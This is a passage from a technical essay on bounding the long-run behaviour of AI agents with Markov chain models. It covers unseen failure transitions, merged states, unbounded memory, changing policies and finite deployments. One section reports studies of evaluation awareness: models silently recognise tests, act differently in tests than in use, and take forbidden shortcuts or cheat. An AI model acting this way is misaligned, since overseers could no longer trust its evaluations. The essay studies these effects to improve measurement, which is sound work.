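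### A transition that never appears in the log

All of these errors shrink as the log grows. The next one does not.

Suppose the real agent can also get permanently stuck while working. From Working it moves to Stuck with a small probability δ, and its probability of staying in Working is lower by the same amount. However small δ is, the long-run share of Stuck is then 1, as it was for the agent that always restarts. If T is the expected number of steps from Working until the agent gets stuck, the number from Degraded is T + 2, because the agent first needs two steps on average to recover. Therefore

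T = 1 + (0.95 − δ) · T + 0.05 · (T + 2),

which gives T = 1.1/δ.

The log may contain no sign of this. With 18,400 visits to Working:

| δ | Chance that the log shows no move from Working to Stuck | Average steps until stuck | True share of Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 1,100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 11,000 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.98 | 1,100,000 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | never | 0 |

If the log contains no such move, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that δ is below about 0.00016. The share of Stuck for an agent that has reached Working could still be either 0 or 1. A longer log lowers the limit on δ, but never to zero. For any number n of visits, if δ is 1/(20n), there is about a 95% chance that the log contains no such move.

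The perturbation formula explains why such a small error matters so much. Suppose the transition from Working to Stuck is deleted from the chain with δ above 0. If h is set to 0 for Stuck, its entry for Working is −1.1/δ, which is minus the expected number of steps until the agent gets stuck. In the row for Working, the deletion moves a probability of δ from the Stuck entry to the Working entry, which contributes δ · (−1.1/δ) = −1.1. An agent that cannot get stuck spends 10/11 of its time in Working, so the share of Stuck changes by −1.1 · 10/11 = −1. As δ gets smaller, the condition number grows in proportion to 1/δ, so its product with the size of the error stays the same.

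Smoothing still gives an arbitrary estimate of the share of Stuck, because the estimate depends on the operator's list of valid transitions and would be the same for any log without a failure. If the list includes a move from Working to Stuck, Laplace smoothing gives that move a probability of about 1/18,400, although it never occurred, and the estimated share of Stuck is 1. The estimated time until the agent gets stuck is then about 20,000 steps, roughly the length of the log, and a log ten times as long would make this estimate ten times as long. If the list excludes the move, the estimated share of Stuck is 0 for an agent that has reached Working.

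Bayesian methods have the same problem. TraceToChain's uncertainty ranges start from a prior distribution that gives every transition some positive probability. Under this prior, δ is certain to be above zero, so the agent is certain to get stuck eventually, no matter how long it has worked without failing. The bootstrap, another common method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random runs from the log. It errs in the opposite direction, because a transition missing from the log is also missing from every sample.

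### Assumptions that make a long-run bound possible

To get a useful long-run bound, the operator needs information that is not in the log. One option is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.001, about 3,000 visits to Working without a move to Stuck are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the move is impossible. If the minimum is one in a million, this takes about three million visits. Methods that estimate unlimited-run properties from samples often assume such a minimum. The assumption is reasonable for a system whose random choices all have sizeable probabilities, but a language model usually gives every possible next word some probability, often a tiny one, so there is no natural minimum. The operator cannot confirm the assumption from the log either, because it concerns events too rare to appear there.

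Another option is to rule transitions out by design, which ProbGuard's test for valid transitions allows. The result is only as reliable as the reason for calling a transition invalid. The fact that the agent has never made a transition is a weak reason, but a lack of permission is a strong one if the restriction is enforced outside the language model.

The operator can also change the system so that no failure is permanent. Suppose a separate program notices whenever the agent is stuck and returns it to Working after 100 steps. Stuck then belongs to the same bottom component as Working and Degraded. For each visit to Working, the agent spends 0.1 steps in Degraded and 100 · δ steps in Stuck on average, so the share of Stuck is

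100δ / (1.1 + 100δ).

With the 95% limit of 0.00016 on δ, this is at most about 1.5%. The same log was earlier consistent with both a share of 0 and a share of 1, but it now gives a useful bound. The operator must still make sure that the restart program works, because if it can fail permanently, the agent can again get stuck forever.

The remaining uncertainty can be carried through the computation as ranges. Ghorbal, Duggirala and colleagues, in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Systems with Ranged Probabilities*, did this for the probability of reaching a state in chains learned from system logs. Ordinary interval arithmetic takes the worst case separately at every step, so it can use a high value for a probability in one place and a low value for the same probability in another. Ghorbal and colleagues instead represented the error in each uncertain probability by its own symbol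 and tracked that symbol through the calculation, so that equal errors could cancel. They computed the main effect of each error exactly and put a simple bound on the small products of errors.

For a 21-state model of an electricity grid, ordinary interval arithmetic bounded the probability of a switch from high to low supply within seven days between 0.55 and 1. The paper's method gave bounds of 0.83 and 0.98. Both sets of bounds are sound only if the true transition probabilities lie within the intervals estimated from the log, which can be established only with some statistical confidence.

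For long-run shares, the operator can treat the estimated ranges as an interval chain and compute the smallest and largest long-run average. All the ranges must hold at once, so each needs a higher confidence than the final result. Estimating 100 transition probabilities instead of one raises the visits needed per state only from 18,400 to about 41,500. But every transition that the operator has not ruled out needs a range that extends above zero, even if it never occurred in the traces. As with coarse cells, such a range for the move from Working to Stuck makes the upper bound useless unless something returns the agent to work.

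## Where the finite-state assumption fails for neural policies

A finite Markov chain can be the wrong model of an agent even when an operator has enough data to estimate every transition probability between its states. The chain assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and never change. These assumptions can fail for neural policies. One state may cover situations in which the agent behaves differently, or the agent's memory may grow without limit. The policy or its environment may change over time. The agent may also behave differently in tests than in use.

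### Merging states that behave differently

Suppose a language-model agent makes more errors when it works from a long transcript of its earlier steps. The following chain describes it exactly:

| From \ to | Fresh | Long | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Long | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

After an error, the agent starts a new transcript one time in ten. Otherwise it adds the error messages to the old one, which makes it long. In the long run, the flow into each state equals the flow out of it:

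0.03 · π(Fresh) = 0.1 · π(Error) and 0.2 · π(Long) = 0.02 · π(Fresh) + 0.9 · π(Error).

The shares are therefore 20/55 for Fresh, 29/55 for Long and 6/55, or 10.9%, for Error.

Now suppose the operator doesn't record transcript length and merges Fresh and Long into a single state, OK. The operator estimates the chain from short tests that all run in Fresh. In these tests, OK leads to Error with probability 0.01, and Error always leads back to OK. The share of Error in this two-state chain is 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%, one eleventh of the true value. A sound solver would confirm 0.99% to as many digits as the operator wants, and more tests in Fresh would only make the estimate of 0.01 more precise.

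Longer tests would reveal the problem. For an agent that starts in Fresh, the expected fraction of steps in Error is 2.8% over the first 10 steps, 8.8% over the first 100 and 10.7% over the first 1,000. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in 2026, after incidents with a model that worked on tasks for long periods. It paused the model's internal use and recommended that tests reflect the situations and length of real runs.

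If the operator knows that the probability of an error in OK always lies between 0.01 and 0.20, an interval Markov chain bounds the long-run share of errors between 0.99% and 16.7%. These bounds are sound but too wide to show whether the agent stays below a limit of, say, 12%. The operator also has to know the upper end of the probability range, which short tests in Fresh do not reveal.

### Correct shares from a process that is not Markov

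Suppose the operator instead has a log from an agent that has been running for a long time. In this log, 20/49 of the OK steps are in Fresh and 29/49 are in Long, so the frequency of moves from OK to Error is

(20 · 0.01 + 29 · 0.20) / 49 = 6/49 ≈ 12.2%.

The two-state chain with this probability has an Error share of (6/49) / (1 + 6/49) = 6/55, which is exactly right.

The merged process is still not a Markov chain. If the agent has just returned to OK from Error, the probability that its next step is an error is 0.1 · 0.01 + 0.9 · 0.20 = 18.1%. If the merged process were a Markov chain, this probability would be 12.2% regardless of what happened before. An operator can use such comparisons to check whether a state needs splitting.

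The shares come out right anyway, and the proof is short. Let Y be the merged state at one step and Y′ the merged state at the next. Let μ(A) be the long-run share of the merged state A, and let Q(A, B) be the fraction of steps in A that lead directly to B. Then, for every merged state B,

sum over all A of μ(A) · Q(A, B) = sum over all A of P(Y = A and Y′ = B) = P(Y′ = B) = μ(B).

The last equality holds because the process is in its long-run regime, where the probability of being in B is the same at every step. The true shares μ therefore satisfy μ = μQ, the equation for the stationary distribution of the estimated chain. If that chain is irreducible, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, the equation has only one solution that sums to 1, so the solver must return μ.

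This proof does not require the next state to depend only on the current one, so it applies to any process that has settled into a long-run regime, including an agent with a large and complicated memory. It does require the estimated chain to be irreducible. If the log includes both permanently stuck agents and agents that still work, the estimated chain has more than one bottom component, and μ is only one of many solutions.

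The result is less useful than it may seem, because anyone with such a log can count the fraction of steps in Error directly. The chain would be worth having if it also answered other questions, but its other answers can be badly wrong. From Long, the first error takes 1/0.2 = 5 steps on average. From Fresh, the expected time T satisfies

T = 1 + 0.97 · T + 0.02 · 5,

which gives 36.7 steps. The merged chain gives 49/6, or 8.2, for any start in OK.

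The figure of 8.2 is right for an agent that has just made an error, since 0.1 · 36.7 + 0.9 · 5 = 8.2. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, study this situation for learning agents that cannot tell some states apart. They call an environment quasi-Markov if the agent always enters a merged state with the same distribution over the detailed states inside it. The merged state then has a single meaningful value, its average value on entry. The start of a run counts as an entry, so OK meets the condition if the agent begins in Error but not if it begins in Fresh.

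The merged chain also cannot predict the effect of a change. Suppose the operator makes the agent start a new transcript after every error. In the merged chain, Error leads to OK with probability 1 before and after the change, so the predicted share of steps spent in Error stays at 10.9%. The actual share falls to 2.7%, because an error now occurs once every 37.7 steps on average.

### Lumpability and error bounds for merged chains

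Lumpability is the condition under which merging states is harmless, and it comes in several forms. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, compare them:

- **Ordinary lumpability:** any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group. The merged process is then a Markov chain for every starting distribution, and the shares of the groups are exact.
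- **Exact lumpability:** for any two states in the same group, the probabilities of moves into them from the states of each group have the same sum. States in the same group then have equal long-run shares.
- **Weak lumpability:** the merged process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution.

Merging Fresh and Long would satisfy ordinary lumpability only if both led to Error with the same probability. A neural policy is unlikely to meet such a condition by chance, because any change in its input can change its output. The operator can enforce part of the condition by giving the network only the merged state as input, as Gross and colleagues did with prompts that describe only the current state. The policy then has the same action probabilities for every state in a group, but the environment must also respond in the same way for each of those states.

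For groups that are only approximately lumpable, Michel and Siegle derive error bounds. Let P and Π be the transition matrices of the full and small chains, and let A be a matrix that divides each group's probability among its detailed states. Taking a step in the small chain and then dividing the result gives ΠA, while dividing first and then taking a step in the full chain gives AP. Let E be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of ΠA − AP. If the small chain starts with the right distribution, the absolute differences between the true and approximate probabilities after k steps sum to at most k · E. This sum can never exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative after 2/E steps.

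For stationary distributions, E limits how much one step of the full chain would change the approximate shares, but not how far those shares are from the true ones. For example, the chain estimated from tests in Fresh gives shares of 99% for Fresh, 0 for Long and 1% for Error. One step of the full chain moves only 2.9% of the total probability, from Fresh to Long, so the absolute changes add up to 0.057. But the absolute differences from the true shares add up to 1.25. Michel and Siegle give a three-state example in which the distance from the true shares is 0.351 although E is 0.344. In another of their examples, the approximate shares equal the true shares although E is 0.25.

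The missing factor is the list h from the certificates for average costs. For the full chain with a cost of 1 in Error, h is −4 for Fresh, −0.55 for Long and 0 for Error. Moving 2.9% of the probability from Fresh to Long therefore changes the share of Error by about 0.029 · 3.45, or 0.099, which is the whole gap between 1% and 10.9%. To bound the error this way, the operator needs the condition number of the full chain, but states are usually merged to avoid analysing that chain.

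Later work is still mainly about the distribution at a given time. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (Michel, 2025) measures error by how much probability is misplaced and how far it would have to move. The bound depends on the chain's curvature K, which describes how quickly the chain brings two distributions together. If K is negative, the bound grows exponentially with time. If K is positive, Michel's inequality implies that the error eventually falls to at most the error rate divided by K, which also bounds the error in the stationary distribution. Using this bound requires proving that K is positive for the full chain.

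*The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains* (2025) describes reduced states that can represent any portion of any original state. The method has zero error for a chosen number of initial steps, but its reduced system is no longer a Markov chain and may not produce valid probabilities.

### Memory that grows without limit

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but it is far too large to enumerate. With 100,000 possible tokens (the units of text that a model processes), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that saves notes to a file has no fixed limit on its memory, so a full description needs infinitely many states.

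One approach truncates the infinite chain and bounds the resulting error. *A Regeneration-based a Posteriori Error Bound for a Markov Chain Stationary Distribution* (Glynn and Zheng, 2025) keeps a finite set of states and picks a reference state in it. Whenever the chain would leave the set, it is sent to the reference state instead. Solving this finite chain gives an approximate stationary distribution. It also gives lower bounds on the expected number of visits to each state in a round trip from the reference state, because cutting a trip short can only remove visits.

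Upper bounds require information about what happens outside the set. Glynn and Zheng obtain it from a drift function, also called a Lyapunov function, which is a nonnegative function g whose expected value after one step from x is at most g(x) − 1 for every state x outside some finite set. Because g falls by at least 1 per step on average outside the finite set and cannot go below zero, the expected time to return to that set from x is at most g(x). A second function, which falls on average by at least the current reward at each step, bounds the expected total reward collected before the return.

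One of their test models is a random walk, which could describe the number of notes an agent keeps. From zero notes the agent always writes one. After that, each step adds a note with probability 1/3 and deletes one with probability 2/3. The function g(x) = 3x is a drift function for this chain, since

1/3 · 3(x + 1) + 2/3 · 3(x − 1) = 3x − 1.

Suppose the operator wants to bound the share of time with 20 or more notes. A round trip from zero notes takes 4 steps on average. The probability that a trip reaches 20 notes is 1/(2²⁰ − 1), about one in a million, and by the drift function the agent then takes at most 60 steps on average to return to zero. A trip therefore includes, on average, at most 0.00006 steps after reaching 20 notes, so the share is at most 0.000014. The true value is about a tenth of this, because the bound also includes steps with fewer than 20 notes on the way back to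 zero.

Glynn and Zheng's general method can give much tighter bounds. They bounded the long-run average of half the number of notes, whose exact value is 0.75. With 1,000 states, the method gave bounds of 0.74999 and 0.75000 in less than half a second. For a queue that empties much more slowly, 1,000 states gave bounds of 130.1 and 137.5 on the average length. With 5,000 states, both bounds were 133.167, and the computation took about seven seconds.

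The user has to supply the drift function, and a suitable one may not exist. If the agent adds and deletes notes with equal probability, it always returns to zero notes eventually, but the expected return time is infinite. If it adds notes more often than it deletes them, it may never return. In both cases, the long-run share of time with any given number of notes is zero. The truncated chain would still produce plausible shares, because it sends the agent back to zero whenever it reaches the limit.

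Kuntz, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Rigorous bounds on the stationary distributions of the chemical master equation*, limit the probability outside the finite set differently, by first bounding long-run averages such as those of x and x². In the notes example, the average of x² is 4.5, so the share of time with 20 or more notes is at most 4.5/400, or 1.1%. Linear programming then gives lower and upper bounds on the shares of the remaining states. They also use a drift function to check that the averages are finite. The method suits chemical reactions, whose rates are simple formulas in the numbers of molecules, but a neural policy has no such formulas.

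The certificates of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues for infinite chains also need functions that meet a condition in every state. Testing an agent with up to 1,000 notes cannot establish how it behaves with a million. The operator can avoid the problem by limiting the memory from outside, for example with a program that deletes the oldest note whenever there are more than 20. If each note also has a maximum length, the number of states is finite. The notes would still have too many possible contents to enumerate, so the operator must merge states and handle the resulting errors.

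### Policies and environments that change

A stationary distribution is specific to one policy in one environment, and developers replace their models often. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations from four successive deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The deployments lasted about two months on average.

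A new version of a model can behave very differently from the previous one. In November 2026, peralice measured how often Anthropic's models took a forbidden shortcut in one test environment (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Claude Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Fable 5.2's behaviour also contradicted a finding peralice had published four days earlier, that telling models about a test often does not stop them from cheating.

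At this pace, some long-run shares cannot be measured before the policy changes. A thousand copies of an agent, each taking one step per second, would need more than seven months to produce the 20 billion steps needed to measure Breach, the one-in-a-million state.

A certificate can make checking a new version less work. For the component {Working, Degraded} of the earlier example chain, the list h with 0 for Working and 1.8 for Degraded gave bounds of 9% and 10% on the share of Degraded. Suppose an update raises the probability of moving from Working to Degraded from 0.05 to 0.06. With the same h, the expression c + Ph − h is now 0.06 · 1.8 = 0.108 in Working and still 0.10 in Degraded. This proves that the new share is between 10% and 10.8%, without solving the chain again. But the operator still needs new data or new queries to the model to find out that the probability is now 0.06.

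The environment can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more within a single deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions during a deployment may explain some of this variation.

Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, model an environment that switches among a finite number of hidden modes, such as a network that is sometimes congested. The modes themselves follow a Markov chain. To evaluate a policy, Amiri and Magnússon average the transition probabilities of all modes, weighted by each mode's long-run share. For long-run shares, this average is reliable only if the modes change quickly. Suppose two modes are equally common:

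| | Working to Degraded | Degraded to Working | Share of Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm mode | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Busy mode | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.23 | 0.07 | 77% |

If the environment picks a mode at random for each step, the agent spends 77% of its time in Degraded. If each mode lasts for thousands of steps, the agent spends 10% of its time in Degraded during calm periods and 90% during busy ones, so the overall share is close to 50%.

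Adding the mode to the state solves this problem because the combined chain has fixed transition probabilities, but the operator must then be able to identify the mode. Amiri and Magnússon prove that, in the worst case, no method can infer a hidden mode from the agent's history more accurately than random guessing. The modes in their worst case do not affect the agent's transitions, so they cannot affect the long-run shares. The proof therefore does not rule out detecting modes that do affect the shares. In the example, a log would contain long periods with few degraded steps and long periods with many.

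If the operator cannot identify the modes, an interval Markov chain can cover all of them. If the probability of degrading is between 0.01 and 0.45 and the probability of recovering is between 0.05 and 0.09, the long-run share of time spent in Degraded is between 10% and 90%, whatever the order of the modes. The ranges could also cover future versions of the policy, but only if the operator has reason to believe that those versions will stay within them.

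### Behaviour in tests and in use

Even a fixed policy may act differently when it recognises a test. One can model this by including in the state whether the agent believes it is being tested. If the agent recognises every test, test data cover only the states where it believes this, and provide no transition probabilities for the states in which it does its real work.

Language models can often recognise tests. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied also represent this difference internally. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports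 that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. These findings came from the laboratory Neo Research, and the Chinese models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026).

Models do not always mention that they have recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

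| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An operator who only searched the model's reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that the newer version recognised fewer tests.

Donnelly and colleagues studied whether a model's internal activity reveals what the model does not mention. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to questions from an exam-style benchmark and in 14.8% of answers in real user conversations. Three families of methods, given no information about what the symbol meant, could not reliably predict it from the model's internal activity. An operator therefore cannot yet count on observing whether the agent believes it is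 in a test, so cannot simply add this belief to the state.

The effect on behaviour varies in size and direction. In peralice's experiment, a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The runs without this line also took place in an artificial environment, so neither 34% nor 57% is the rate in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

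Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models act as agents when they encounter warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations, contrary to the expectation that models behave better when they suspect a test. Telling the agents that they were in a test had no significant effect. Telling them what the test measured changed their success rates considerably, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. An operator therefore cannot assume that the rate of bad behaviour in tests is a lower bound on the rate in real use, or an upper bound.

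Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more like real use. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. The new model showed about as much awareness of being tested as models do in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. On the subset that OpenAI's usual collections of difficult prompts also covered, the method was correct in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

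The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the true ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a form of cheating that involves a calculator tool. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Errors of this size make the long-run share of time an agent spends in a state very uncertain. If the method predicts that an agent moves from Working to Degraded with probability 0.01, and the agent recovers with probability 0.5, the predicted share of time in Degraded is 2%. If the 0.01 is off by up to a factor of five in either direction, the true share could be anywhere between 0.4% and 9%.

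The method also relies on conversations with the old model, so the problem of merged states returns. Suppose the old version of the agent with the transcript started a new transcript after every error, and the new version does so after only one error in ten. Their error probabilities in Fresh and Long are the same. In the old version's log, 10/11 of the OK steps are in Fresh, so the new version makes an error in only 2.7% of its simulated responses from OK. A two-state chain with this probability has an Error share of 2.7%, while the new version's true share is 10.9%. One-step frequencies give the right shares for merged states only if the steps come from the new version's own long-run behaviour. This kind of inaccuracy was modest in Williams and colleagues' data. They estimate that the old conversations alone would have put predictions for GPT-5.4 off by at most a factor of about 2.5, and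 that most of the largest inaccuracies came from differences between the simulated and real tools. But their main predictions concern single responses in ChatGPT conversations, and an agent that works for thousands of steps has more opportunity to reach situations its predecessor rarely saw.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes this simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each method falls short. Monitoring in use comes closest to measuring a long-run share, since it can count how often the agent is in a bad state. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get the data because user conversations are private. Williams and colleagues found that outsiders can run the simulation on public collections of conversations instead, but that the predictions are weaker.

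## What a long-run figure says about a deployment of limited length

An operator who runs an agent for 10,000 steps may learn little from its long-run shares, even if a finite chain describes the agent correctly and a solver has bounded those shares tightly. The shares are averages over all possible runs and unlimited time, whereas a deployment consists of one or more runs of limited length.

### One agent and many agents

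In the example chain, the long-run share of bad steps is 2/11, or 18.2%, but this is an average over runs, and no single run settles at it. One agent in ten gets stuck at the start and spends all its later time in a bad state. The others spend 1/11 of their time, or 9.1%, in Degraded. Meggendorfer illustrates the definition of the stationary distribution with a similar chain, which enters a state p and stays there with probability 1/2, and otherwise never visits p again. The long-run share of p is 1/2 on average, but either 0 or 1 in each run.

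An operator with 1,000 agents can use the overall figure, which means that about 182 of them will be in a bad state at any time. A customer who depends on one agent needs to know that it has a 10% chance of being useless and will otherwise be degraded 9.1% of the time. The software computes both numbers before it multiplies them, so it can report them separately without extra computation.

Within a single bottom component, the fraction of time spent in each state converges to that state's long-run share in almost every run, but a run of limited length will deviate from it somewhat. *Mixing and Concentration by Ricci Curvature* (2014) restates a bound by Paulin for a chain that starts in its stationary distribution. The variance of the fraction over N steps is at most 4V/(N · g), where V is the variance for a single step and g, the pseudo spectral gap, measures how fast the chain converges.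 For the share of Degraded within {Working, Degraded}, V is 10/121 and g is about 0.80. The standard deviation over 10,000 steps is therefore at most 0.64 percentage points, compared with an exact value of 0.47.

### How long the average takes to settle

The mixing time measures how long the effect of a chain's starting state takes to fade. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set of states. Let d(t) be the distance between the chain's distribution after t steps from the worst possible start and its stationary distribution. The mixing time τ is the first t at which d(t) is at most 1/4. For the chain on {Working, Degraded}, the worst start is Degraded, and d(t) is 10/11 · 0.45ᵗ. This is 0.41 after one step and 0.18 after two, so the mixing time is two steps.

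After k mixing times, the distance is at most 1/2ᵏ. The distances at all steps therefore add up to at most τ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2τ, which gives

|expected share over the first N steps − long-run share| ≤ 2τ/N.

For 1,000 steps of the example component, this bound is 0.4 percentage points. For the slower agent, which degrades with probability 0.0005 and recovers with probability 0.005, the mixing time is 235 steps, and the bound for 1,000 steps is 47 percentage points, too loose to be useful. An agent that starts in Working spends about 7.5% of its first 1,000 steps in Degraded, compared with 9.1% in the long run.

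The certificates for average costs often give a tighter bound, and they don't require the mixing time. Their proof adds up one inequality per step, so it also covers runs of limited length. If the largest and smallest entries of the list h differ by κ, each bound on the long-run average loosens by at most κ/N for a run of N steps. The list with 0 for Working and 1.8 for Degraded gave a long-run share between 9% and 10%. Its κ is 1.8, so the expected share over 1,000 steps is between 8.82% and 10.18% from either starting state.

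A chain that has not yet reached a set of states with a large long-run share cannot have mixed. In *Mixing times are hitting times of large sets*, Peres and Sousi (2011) prove that, for time-reversible chains with an added probability of staying put, the mixing time equals the longest expected time to reach any such set, up to constant factors.

Without that extra probability, a periodic chain never mixes. In the chain that alternates between A and B, the distance stays at 1/2. *Information divergences of Markov chains and their applications* (2023) therefore also uses the Cesàro mixing time, which compares the stationary distribution with the average of the first t distributions. For the alternating chain and the same threshold of 1/4, the Cesàro mixing time is two steps.

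### Permanent failures and repairs

If Working also leads to Stuck with probability 10⁻⁶ per step, the long-run share of Stuck is 1, but the mixing time is about 1.5 million steps. For an agent that begins in Working, shorter deployments look very different:

| Steps in the deployment | Chance of getting stuck | Expected share of steps in Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.45% |
| 100,000 | 8.7% | 4.4% |
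| 1,000,000 | 60% | 34% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.99% | 89% |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% |

An operator who rejected the agent for a 10,000-step deployment because of its long-run share would be rejecting it for something that happens in fewer than one such deployment in a hundred.

Suppose people notice stuck agents and return them to Working with probability 0.001 per step, so a repair takes 1,000 steps on average. As with the earlier restart program, Stuck is no longer permanent, and its long-run share falls from 100% to 0.001/1.101, or about 0.09%. The agent has not changed, and its chance of getting stuck at least once in 10,000 steps is still 0.9%.

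The figure now depends on the repair process as much as on the agent. If repairs take 10,000 steps on average, the share rises to 0.9%, and if they take 100, it falls to 0.009%. An agent that gets stuck twice as often has almost the same share if people repair it twice as fast. So a long-run share from one company's deployment may not apply to another company that runs the same agent with fewer staff.

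### One long outage or many short ones

Equal long-run shares can also hide very different patterns of failure. The two versions of the {Working, Degraded} component, with fast and slow transitions, both have a share of 1/11 for Degraded:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of degrading, and of recovering | 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.0005 and 0.005 |
| Average length of an outage | 2 steps | 200 steps |
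| Outages per 10,000 steps | about 455 | about 4.5 |
| Chance of no outage in the first 1,000 steps from Working | below 10⁻²² | 61% |
| Standard deviation of the share over 10,000 steps | 0.5 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |

The slow agent would show no fault in three out of five trials of 1,000 steps. Whether its long outages are worse than short ones depends on the task. A two-step outage may only delay an email, but an agent that monitors a hospital ward should not be degraded for 200 steps in a row.

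*Stability in Graphs and Games* (2016) discusses two additions to the average reward. One is the long-run variance, the average squared deviation of the reward from its mean. It cannot distinguish these two agents, because a reward of 0 or 1 with mean ρ always has variance ρ(1 − ρ), whatever order the rewards come in. The other, which does distinguish them, is a limit on the average within a window of fixed length that slides along the run, similar to a minimum bitrate for streaming video. Choosing a policy that meets such limits is computationally hard. In *Multiple Mean-Payoff Optimization under Local Stability Constraints*, Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2024) give what they call the first efficient and scalable solution for Markov decision processes.

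### Failure within a time limit

For a deployment of known length N, the most direct measure is the probability of failure within N steps. It is also easier to compute than a long-run share, because N steps of value iteration give it exactly, apart from rounding, with no need for a convergence test.

This probability also depends less on transitions missing from the data. The log of 18,400 visits to Working without a move to Stuck left the long-run share of Stuck undecided between 0 and 1, but it shows with 95% confidence that the probability of the agent getting stuck within 100 steps is at most 1.6%.

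Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function under stated conditions for a specified period, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) applies this definition to language-model agents. The paper also adopts the mean time between failures, which can mislead when failures cluster early. With the added probability of 10⁻⁶, an agent that begins in Start takes 990,001 steps on average to get stuck, but one in ten gets stuck at the first step.

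Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a three-state chain to show why recovery matters. At each step, a clean agent picks up an error with probability 0.03. An agent with an error fails permanently with probability 0.05 and recovers with probability r. These values are illustrative, not measured. Solving the chain for two values of r gives:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.25 |
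|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of failure | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of failure within 100 steps | 89% | 36% |
| Average steps until failure | 53 | 220 |

An operator who looks only at the long-run share has no reason to improve recovery, although doing so cuts the chance of failure within 100 steps by more than half. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude as the annotator. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. We cannot estimate r from these figures, because they leave out the runs in which agents recovered and succeeded.

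Estimating the probability of failure within a limited time from tasks of different lengths is also difficult. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If so, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The evaluation group METR had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Given the 59-minute result, Ord's model predicts 80% success on tasks of 19 minutes, not 15.

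In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the data cannot show this either. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the easier ones remain, so the overall failure rate can fall even if it is constant within every task. Similarly, in the example chain, 10% of agents get stuck at the first step from Start, after which the rate is about one in a million.

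Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models did the same task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered their accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. An operator therefore cannot assume that the first 1,000 steps of a long job will go as well as a job of only 1,000 steps.

### Behaviour before a permanent failure

An operator may also want to know how an agent behaves while it still works, which the quasi-stationary distribution describes. If a chain starts in this distribution, then its distribution after any number of steps, given that it has not yet failed, is the same. According to *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains* (2024), the idea dates back to Wright's 1931 work on gene frequencies, and Bartlett later coined the term.

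Let Q be the transition matrix without the rows and columns of the failure states. If the remaining states can all reach one another, there is exactly one quasi-stationary distribution μ. It satisfies

μQ = γμ,

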